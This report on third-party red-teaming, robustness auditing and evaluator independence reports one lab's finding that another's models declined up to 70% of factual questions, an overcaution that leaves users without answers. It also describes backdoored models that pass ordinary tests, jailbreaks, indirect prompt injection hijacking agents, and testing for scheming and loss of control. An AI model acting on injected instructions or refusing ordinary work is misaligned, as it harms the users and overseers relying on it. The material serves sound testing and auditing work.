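# Third-Party Red-Teaming and Resilience Testing of Machine-Learning Models

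## What it means to test a model's resilience

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Testing a model's resilience means putting it under worse conditions than its developers planned for, such as damaged inputs, unfamiliar surroundings or a person who wants it to fail, and recording what happens. Testers are usually called first parties if they developed the model, second parties if they are purchasers who mean to use it, and third parties if they are neither.

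Resilience testing needs a fixed vocabulary because engineers, security researchers and auditors use the same few words to mean different things. Suppose, for example, that a company uses an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, to read road signs from a camera on a van. Every camera adds noise, a random speckle that gets worse in poor light. The company wants the classifier to identify at least 90% of signs correctly even when the noise reaches a stated severity.

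### Robustness and resilience

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both robustness and resilience. A system is robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep functioning through such changes and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

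For the van, robustness means meeting the 90% target under the stated noise. Resilience also covers what happens once performance falls below it. Suppose there are two classifiers. The first scores 92% under the stated noise, so it is robust to that noise, but it isn't resilient to mud. When mud covers half the lens, it keeps naming signs with full confidence and gets most of them wrong. The second scores only 86% and misses the target, but it is resilient to mud. When the picture becomes unreadable, it returns no answer, the van slows down and hands over to the driver, and normal service resumes once someone wipes the lens. Which classifier a buyer should prefer depends largely on how often mud covers the lens.

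Robustness and resilience overlap more than this suggests. NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in settings that nobody anticipated, which is close to degrading safely. It also gives a second, narrower definition of resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. In practice, a robustness test measures performance under a given condition. A resilience test has to follow the system over time and record how far performance drops, whether an alarm goes off, what the system does in the meantime and how long it takes to recover. Much of that happens outside the model, since a classifier that must always return a label cannot fail safely on its own.

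Security is broader still. NIST treats resilience as one part of it, alongside measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks. For example, a thief who copies the classifier's files breaches the company's security but doesn't affect how well the van reads signs.

### The four parts of a robustness claim

The claim "our classifier is robust" cannot be tested as it stands. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions, to stated acceptance criteria. To be testable, the claim must specify the system, behaviour, conditions and criteria.

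Testers first specify the system to be tested, which might be a named version of the model alone or the whole chain of camera, image-processing code and model. The choice matters because failures can arise where these parts connect. A classifier that does well on files from a hard disk may do badly in the van because the camera's software compresses each picture before the model receives it.

The behaviour here is naming the sign correctly. This needs stating because a different choice of behaviour gives a very different claim. If stop signs make up 5% of the images, a classifier could misread every one of them and still reach 90% accuracy overall, so a company that cares about stop signs needs a second claim specifically about them.

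The condition here is camera noise, and the test needs a more precise description than "noisy". It could specify, for example, Gaussian noise (random shifts in brightness that follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence gathered under one condition does not establish robustness under another, so a model that passes the noise test may still fail under blur, fog or changes in lighting.

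The last element is the acceptance criterion, which determines whether the model passes or fails. Here it is a minimum accuracy of 90%. In other claims, it is a maximum change in the output or a maximum probability of error.

Put together, the claim is short enough to write as a formula. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ a test image, $y_i$ its correct label and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise added to it. The accuracy over $n$ test images at noise level $\sigma$ is

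$$\text{acc}(\sigma)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\varepsilon_i)=y_i\big],\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The test passes if $\text{acc}(0.1)\geq 0.90$. Whether a pass on $n$ chosen images supports the claim about the van on the road is a further question, and a large part of auditing consists of answering it.

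### Threat models and classes of attack

Some disturbances, unlike camera noise, are deliberate. The condition in the claim then has to describe the attacker. This description is called the threat model, and it consists of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. The formula above averages over random noise, but an attacker can search for the one faint pattern that this classifier misreads. A model may therefore do well on random noise and badly on chosen noise of the same strength.

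*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of attacks on machine-learning systems. It divides attacks on models that predict or classify into three broad classes.

- **Evasion** attacks alter the input while the model is in use. In a well-known example, stickers on a stop sign lead a classifier to read it as a speed-limit sign, while a human driver still sees a stop sign.
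- **Poisoning** attacks corrupt the training. In an early case from 2008, researchers put doctored messages into the training mail of a spam filter, and the filter began to block legitimate mail.
- **Privacy** attacks draw out information about the training data or about the model itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who can establish that a certain person's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis.

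These attacks affect the company's accuracy claim for the van in different ways. Evasion directly undermines the accuracy figure. Crude poisoning usually lowers it too, because it worsens the model's overall performance. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that trains the model to misread only images that carry a particular mark. Ordinary test images lack the mark, so the classifier still passes. A privacy attack need not affect accuracy at all. The company can therefore test its claim honestly, report a true result and still have a compromised classifier.

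Real attackers may also use simpler methods than those in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had made these with simple image edits, without the mathematical optimisation common in the literature. A threat model that assumes a highly skilled attacker is a sensible guard against the worst case, but it can miss the simpler attacks that occur in practice.

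Large language models are also open to poisoning and privacy attacks, and they face two further kinds of attack because they take instructions in ordinary language. With a misuse prompt, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get an answer that the developer has tried to block. NIST's broader term is a direct prompting attack, and a "jailbreak" is the common case. With injected instructions, or indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, document or email that the model will later read on behalf of an innocent user. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. Attacks can do more harm as models increasingly act through software tools. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, and a hijacked agent can send files or run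 code.

The four-part claim also applies fairly well to a model's resilience. For an assistant that reads and answers a company's mail, the system is a named version of the assistant with its tools and settings. The behaviour is that it forwards no mail in response to instructions inside a message. The condition is a threat model in which the attacker can write one incoming email and controls nothing else. The company might set the criterion that fewer than 1 in 100 attack attempts succeed.

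A criterion of zero failures would be much harder to defend. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A patient attacker can therefore still trigger a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. This is a reason to state the attacker's number of attempts and level of access in any claim of resilience, and to doubt claims that set no such limits.

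Research on these attacks predates current models. Around 2004, researchers showed they could get messages past the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to construct inputs that fool neural networks, which Szegedy's group named "adversarial examples". Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers in the literature from 2021 to July 2024. Shared testbeds date from about 2022, when NIST first released Dioptra, a platform for repeatable experiments. According to *Motivation*, a page of the platform's documentation, NIST built it because evaluators have to cover so many combinations of attack, defence, model and dataset. Outside testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, became a visible practice in 2023. In March, OpenAI reported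 that outside experts had probed its GPT-4 model before release, and in November the British government set up an institute for such work.

### Tests, red teams and audits

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about outside testing comes from there.

A resilience test is an observation of how a model performs under specific conditions. For example, if a tester adds a specified type and amount of noise to 10,000 pictures of road signs and the classifier identifies 9,130 of them correctly, its accuracy is 91.3%. That result holds for those pictures, that noise and that version of the model.

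Vassilev and colleagues define red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A red team for the van would go beyond the stated noise to try dusk, rain, a cracked lens and a sign half behind a tree, and would spend most of its time on the conditions where the classifier became unreliable. The resulting list of failures is hard to turn into a rate, since the team went looking for bad cases. Ten misread signs do not refute the 90% claim, which allows one sign in ten to be misread. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of resilience, because a better team might have found some.

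The history of defences against adversarial examples shows why the search matters. Researchers repeatedly published a defence and reported success against existing attacks, only for others to break it with a stronger one. In one paper that Vassilev and colleagues discuss, Florian Tramèr and his co-authors got past 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The fixed tests had given correct observations, but they had not included an opponent who knew about the defence.

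In an audit, the auditor takes a claim, a scope and a set of criteria and judges whether the available evidence supports the claim. Test results are one part of that evidence, along with logs, monitoring data, documentation and development records. An auditor of the van who saw the 91.3% would want to know whether the 10,000 pictures resemble what the camera records in November, whether the company tested the version it is about to install, and how anyone chose 0.1 as the right severity. The auditor might accept that the number is correct and still find that it does not support the claim. Audits also become outdated, because with a new camera or a retrained model, last year's evidence may describe a system that no longer exists.

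There is still no consensus on what an audit of this kind should contain. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify how an auditor should check this. To help fill this gap, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 and drew from them 43 requirements for any framework for auditing robustness. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and the supply chain. The list is useful as a checklist, and the survey shows that practitioners find its items reasonable, but the researchers have yet to evaluate it in real audits, so it is unknown whether using it would catch a bad claim.

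### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends on how much of the system they can inspect. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs, such as noisy pictures of signs, and sees only outputs, such as the signs' names. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the raw scores the classifier uses to pick its label. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each picture. A white-box tester can work out which disturbance would degrade the classifier's performance most, while a black-box tester has to search for it by trial and error.

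Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: code, documentation, training data, logs, internal test results and the staff who can explain them. Testers can use it to answer questions that they can't settle by querying the model. For example, if the 10,000 test pictures were also among the training pictures, the 91.3% may reflect memory more than skill at reading signs. Comparing the two sets of files is the quickest way to find out whether they overlap.

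The literature does not use these labels uniformly. Vassilev and colleagues apply them to attackers and assume a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, whereas Owotogbe and colleagues apply them to auditors and do not count training data as part of white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues also class attacks that use the model's raw scores as black-box, although the definitions above would make them grey-box. A report of "white-box testing" should therefore list what the tester had access to.

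## Developer, purchaser and auditor: three positions from which a model is tested

How much of a model a tester can inspect depends mostly on the tester's relation to it. A laboratory that trained a model has the weights, while a hospital that rents the same model over the internet sees only its answers, even if the hospital employs better testers. The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" describe these relations, not the testers' skill.

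### Where the terms come from

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from conformity assessment, the work of showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. The vocabulary grew out of the certification of manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) long kept it in a general guide, then gave it its own standard, ISO/IEC 17000, in 2004. The second edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines a test as first-party if the provider of the object carries it out, second-party if the tester has a "user interest" in the object, as a purchaser does, and third-party if the tester is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

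An organisation's position depends on its relationship to what it is testing, so one organisation can hold all three. A software company that sells a chatbot is a first party when it tests the chatbot, a second party when it tests the language model it rents to run the chatbot, and a third party when it tests a model it had no part in developing and does not plan to use.

A test by an outside firm can still be a first- or second-party test. Under ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant does second-party testing if a hospital engages it and controls the work, and first-party testing if the developer controls the work. ISO/IEC also count investors and promoters as first parties. On that reading, a cloud company that tests the model of a laboratory it partly owns is closer to the developer than to an auditor.

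ISO 19011, the guidelines for auditing management systems (the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run itself), has the same three-way division. An organisation's audit of itself is first-party, a customer's audit of its supplier is second-party, and a certification body's audit is third-party. ISO 19011 gives government agencies as an example of third-party auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 17000 places consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users, alongside central procurement offices. For machine-learning models, it is simpler to classify testers by whether they developed the model or are acquiring it. A regulator does neither, so it is a third party, while a procurement office is a purchaser. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* divides testing in the same way, with developers testing during development, purchasers during acquisition and third parties during audits.

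### What the developer and the auditor can see

A developer can see nearly everything about its own model, including the weights, training data, earlier versions and failed tests. It tests to decide what to fix and whether to release the model, and only the developer can retrain the model when a test fails. But it knows little about where the model will be used. A laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model doesn't have its customers' records, software or staff to test with.

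The developer also has a release date to meet, and its testers may share the assumptions of the people who designed the defences. Florian Tramèr and his co-authors broke 13 defences that had passed their own developers' tests.

An outside auditor sees only what someone agrees to show it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that every audit follow a written access policy stating what the auditor may inspect, for how long, and how the restrictions limit the conclusion. The auditor checks whether a stated claim holds, which is a narrower question than whether the model is good. It can't repair the model, but it can refuse to support the claim or insist on a more modest one.

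An auditor is likely to miss problems outside its scope. If a developer hires one to examine jailbreaks, the auditor has little reason to check whether the model confuses milligrams with micrograms. Depending on who pays, it may also have reason to keep the client happy. Unlike the purchaser, it doesn't have to work with the model afterwards.

### Testing before purchase

The purchaser wants to know whether the model will do a particular job in a particular place. It has a supply of real inputs and a good idea of how serious each kind of mistake would be, which the developer and auditor usually lack. It usually has black-box access to the model, but it can change the instructions and software around the model and decide when a person must approve an answer. Until it signs the contract, it can also choose a different supplier.

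That last option makes the acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer accepts it, more valuable than a similar test a year later. Once a hospital has paid for a system, trained its staff and retired the old one, the people who chose the system have a strong reason to interpret a poor result generously. A careful buyer therefore sets the pass mark before seeing any results. It also withholds its test cases from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to them.

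The number of test cases limits what an acceptance test can find. If a model fails on a proportion $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independently chosen test cases include at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails once in 1,000 cases, a buyer who tests 300 has about a 26% chance of seeing a failure, so the result would probably be clean. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 cases. Even specialists can underestimate the number needed. In a guest article for a Singaporean report on purchasers' tests, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. By the calculation used for the 300 cases, 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. A buyer with a few hundred cases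 can find common failures, but to find rare ones it has to search deliberately or rely on somebody else's evidence.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, instructs US federal agencies to test AI before they buy it. According to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must decide at the start whether a purchase involves "high-impact" AI, broadly the uses with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Their solicitations and contracts must cover performance validation, testing before the award, and protections against lock-in to one supplier. These protections also matter for testing, because an agency that can't change suppliers can do little about a bad result.

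A companion memo covers agencies' own use of AI. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also safely stop using AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the required practices but must publish the waiver. These requirements don't show how well agencies test or how often products fail.

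Banks have been testing other people's models for longer. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have models, including purchased ones, validated by people with a degree of independence from the models' developers and users. If a supplier didn't disclose its code, the bank was to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and watching how the output changes, and on comparisons with other models. The bank was also to plan for the possibility that the supplier would withdraw the product. The validators work for the bank, so this is still second-party testing, but it is done by people who didn't choose the model.

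### Testing inside the buyer's own application

A purchaser usually connects a language model to documents, databases and other software, and the combination can fail where the model alone would not. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot to test such combinations. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes matching 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of users. The rules required an external tester to examine the whole application.

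Five of the 17 were both purchasers and developers. These companies, such as Tookitaki, which makes an anti-money-laundering assistant, had acquired a language model and built a product on it for business clients. A bank that later bought such a product would have to treat these tests as the supplier's evidence, even though an outside firm ran them.

The tests themselves were quite specific to each business:

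- The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to Tookitaki's assistant and damaged them with missing values, injected errors and faulty numbers and logic.
- At Changi Airport, one firm tried to draw unsafe content out of the visitors' chatbot while another simulated large numbers of passengers. One measure was false refusal, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. An auditor with a brief to look for harmful answers might never count these, but an airport has to deal with the stranded passenger.
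- Standard Chartered, a bank, had a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. PwC measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted facts, and how similar the drafts were when the input stayed the same.

The bank used its similarity score as a measure of robustness, but the score only measures whether the tool produces similar output under unchanged conditions. A tool that made the same mistake every time could score very well, and the score does not show how the tool would handle a client file with an error in it.

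Purchasers in the pilot worried most about inaccuracy, which topped the list of risks with 15 use cases, while security had three. This is understandable, since 12 of the applications were for internal users and 12 had a person checking the output. But an internal tool that reads outside documents is still vulnerable to injected instructions, which its users may never notice. Purchasers have more reason to look for failures their staff will complain about than for an attack nobody has yet tried on them.

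Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Finding or generating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 applications. The speed or availability of the connection to the application limited testing in five cases, and confidentiality, privacy or security rules did so in five. The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) describes both kinds of limit in the test of a public health-information service. In four cases the tester could not see in enough detail what happened between the application's input and its output.

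The organisers chose not to see the results, so the pilot is useful evidence of how purchasers test and the obstacles they face, but it does not measure how resilient the 17 applications were. The scheme has since continued as a "sandbox", and by May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

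A test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore shows in more detail what a purchaser can learn. The hospital had an application that read reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and the related tissue samples. It extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommended a follow-up interval based on a US guideline. The hospital wanted to eventually deploy it at scale without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a general-purpose quality metric but wasn't sure it could trust the scores. Such a metric may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the summary useless.

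In the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consulting firm SoftServe separately compared the application's extracted facts and its recommendations with answers that medical experts had prepared for about 100 anonymised reports. It also wrote the guideline as ordinary code to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts. The testing took about 30 hours.

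The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe released some findings. In some cases the recommendation was right although one of the facts behind it was wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error in one doesn't always change the result. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which could have changed the recommendation for another patient. SoftServe also found that its own code had left out some unusual cases, so a mismatch could come from an error in either the test or the application.

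Two things limit what the hospital can conclude. By the project's own assessment, 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. The hospital had also slightly altered its instructions to the model so that the facts were in a format the code could read. This was reasonable, but it meant that the tested system differed a little from the one the doctors had been using, and even small changes in instructions can affect a language model's output.

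A purchaser who changes an application's instructions after a failed test needs to repeat the tests the application had already passed, because the change can cause new failures. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes a simulated patient for medical students in which fixing one problem occasionally caused another.

### Contracts and hosted models

A purchaser's ability to test a model depends a good deal on its contract. The purchaser needs permission to attack the product, because a supplier's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. It needs enough of the logs to tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the retrieved documents or the software between them. It also needs notice of changes, because the developer of a hosted model can alter it and the purchaser may have no way to tell except that the answers look different. Notice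 is most useful if the old version stays available for a while, so that the purchaser can run the same cases on both.

Many purchasers have no contract with the model's developer. A hospital may buy from a software company that rents a model from a laboratory, which runs it on a cloud company's computers. The hospital's right to notice then depends on the software company's, because the software company can pass on only what the laboratory tells it.

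The 44th requirement in the list that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026 covers audits of systems that depend on outside components. It is the one requirement that came from practitioners' comments. One practitioner pointed to supply-chain risks and to auditors' restricted access to outside components. Another asked for guidance on auditing foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) and services reached through a programming interface. Under the requirement, an audit should identify the outside models, data, software and services that could affect the robustness claim, and assess how the system would behave if one of them failed or changed. Where the auditor can't examine a component, the audit should state how that limits the conclusion.

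The requirement has less survey evidence than the others because the surveyed practitioners never rated it, although earlier studies support the concern. To help auditors meet it, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest bills of materials, which list a product's components. A version for AI also covers models, datasets and settings. From such a list, the hospital could learn which model its supplier uses and whom to ask about it, but not how the model behaves. For a hosted model, the hospital would also have to take the entry on trust.

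### One triage assistant, three positions

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for its emergency department. The assistant reads a nurse's notes and any letter from the patient's own doctor, then suggests how urgently someone should see the patient. A software company developed the assistant, and a laboratory developed and hosts the language model it uses. The health authority appoints an outside auditor. The worst failure is for the assistant to rate a patient with a heart attack as routine.

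The laboratory is a first party for its model and can test whether it gives sound medical answers and resists injected instructions. The software company is a first party for its assistant and can test it on invented patients. The hospital could discover in an afternoon that its nurses write "CP" for chest pain while the children's clinic next door uses it for cerebral palsy. The laboratory and the software company are unlikely to discover this because neither has the hospital's notes.

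The hospital could also run the assistant silently beside its nurses before relying on it, to see how it performs on a busy Saturday night. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes similar trials in Britain, in which a medical AI product worked alongside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but its outputs played no part in decisions about patients. The hospital could also deliberately disconnect the model to see whether patients still get an urgency rating.

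| Failure | Laboratory and software company | Hospital | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in a letter changes the urgency | Can find it by attacking the model and the assistant | Can find it, but may not think to try | Can find it if attacks are in scope |
| Local abbreviations mislead the model | Unlikely to find it without the hospital's notes | Well placed to find it | Can find it if the hospital shares its notes |
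| The test patients were also in the training data | The laboratory can check directly | Cannot check | Can check only with access to the training data |
| No rating appears when the hosted model is offline | The software company can test its own part | Can rehearse the whole event | Can find it if the scope covers the department |
| The assistant drops the end of a long letter | The software company could find it, but only with long letters | Can find it, but only with long letters | Can find it, but only with long letters |
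| Past urgency ratings were themselves wrong | Unlikely to find it | Can find it by following up patients | Can find it with records of what happened later |

All of them could miss the failures in the bottom two rows. Suppose the software company cuts off letters after a fixed length to save money. The laboratory tests its model on long documents, which the model reads well because nothing has been cut. The software company tests with invented letters, which are short. The hospital draws its test cases from nurses' notes, which are also short, and gives the auditor the same sample. Everyone tests in good faith and the assistant passes every test, but it then misses a patient's heart condition because it appears on the last page of a four-page letter.

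The wrong ratings are harder to detect. Suppose the hospital's nurses have for years given too low a priority to women whose heart attacks began without chest pain. If the nurses' past ratings serve as the correct answers, an assistant scores higher by repeating the mistake than by avoiding it. A second tester using the same answers would get the same result. To find the error, somebody has to compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients, which takes longer and requires records that the laboratory and the software company probably can't see.

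### Buyers who fine-tune, and rival laboratories

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the hospital fine-tunes the triage model on its own notes, it remains a purchaser of the original model and becomes the developer of the new one. Earlier tests by the laboratory and the auditor then apply to a model that the hospital no longer uses. Testing only the new model's urgency ratings would not be enough, because further training can also alter behaviour the hospital did not mean to change, such as resistance to injected instructions. The hospital may have a developer's responsibilities but lack a developer's access, since it might never hold the weights if the laboratory does the fine-tuning on its own servers.

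Writing new instructions for a model is a milder case. Changi General Hospital's application used a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's model Claude through a government platform. Whoever fine-tuned the model is the first party for that version, and the hospital, which created the application, is the first party for the application as a whole.

A rival laboratory is also difficult to classify. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results in August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other's tests could run. Anthropic tested for tendencies such as flattering the user and helping with misuse, while OpenAI tested for problems such as jailbreaks and invented facts. Each was a third party because it had not developed the models it tested and was not acquiring them.

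Still, a rival is hardly a disinterested tester. It gains if the other company's model looks bad, and since both laboratories were going to publish, each also had a reason to be polite. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The laboratories were independent of each other, but their position gave no assurance that they were impartial.

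The findings that went against the tester's interest are the easiest to believe. In simulated settings, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, though it was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's. It also reported that they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini and declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. A high refusal rate reduces false answers but makes a model less useful, and the right balance depends on the job. A hospital considering a model for its triage desk would have to determine that balance using its own patients' notes, which neither laboratory had.

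## Kinds of outside tester, and what makes one independent

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models were unusual, because most outside testing of frontier models comes from organisations with no rival model to sell. These organisations differ a good deal in how they get access, who pays them, and how free they are to report a bad result.

### The main kinds of outside tester

Laboratories invite some testers to examine a model before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, studies how well models work without supervision and how people might lose control of them. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, tests models' hacking skills, and the non-profit SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone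 make a biological weapon. Laboratories usually give these testers access to the model over the internet, often for no more than a week or two.

Developers regard outside testing mainly as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, apply independent methods and bring in expertise the company lacks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations, cited in 75 of the "system cards" that developers publish with new models, to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations test models for several developers, and in some cases the developer helped to fund the organisation testing its model. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some of these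 ties.

Governments also have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers for money. But both have relied on voluntary agreements to get access to unreleased models, so they still depend on developers' consent. They don't need consent to test models whose weights anyone can download, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

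In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced such a partnership in September with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and gave similar access to six METR staff in October.

Anyone with an account can test a released model without an invitation. University researchers do much of this work, usually on grants. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that these researchers outnumber a developer's own testers, bring a wider range of expertise, respond quickly to new problems and have no conflicts of interest. The last claim is too strong, since an academic can build a career on a dramatic result. The paper also reserves "third-party" for these researchers and calls contracted evaluators "second-party", a term that usually refers to purchasers. Comparing studies of "third-party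 testing" therefore requires checking which testers each study includes.

Public red-teaming events bring in far more people. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 people attacked models supplied by eight developers. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a competition, backed by Britain's institute among others, in which entrants tried 1.8 million times to hijack 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Sponsors typically cover the costs and prizes, and the organisers choose the targets. A crowd tries many kinds of attack, but its success rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because people repeat whatever works.

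### Five questions about independence

A tester may be independent in one respect and not in another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists as one condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also wants them to have financial and operational independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Readers deciding how much to trust a report can ask who chose the scope, who paid, and who could publish the findings, redact them or end the work.

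**Who chooses the scope?** SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Even a perfect review of that chapter could reveal nothing about whether Anthropic's agents obey instructions. A developer can also narrow the scope by allowing too little time. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR published by KPBS, SecureBio agreed to a five-day pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cut back its plans to fit, but then got four working days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power.

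METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges help in kind from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, in the form of access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). METR has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It also shares a building with some laboratory staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of the companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

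Accenture has a more direct financial tie to Anthropic, which pays for its evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. They also have a separate business relationship to promote the use of AI tools in companies. In September more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture does not seem to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

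Developers and evaluators argued for much of the autumn about who may publish evaluation results. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial freedom. A Reuters report in the Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

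Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can demand redactions from evaluators in the upper two tiers, but they can challenge the redactions in public.

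A tester can publish its findings without showing every reader the full report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the assessed company and an oversight body, and giving purchasers the findings that bear on their own use. A hospital could then learn how a model handles its triage notes without learning how the company trained it.

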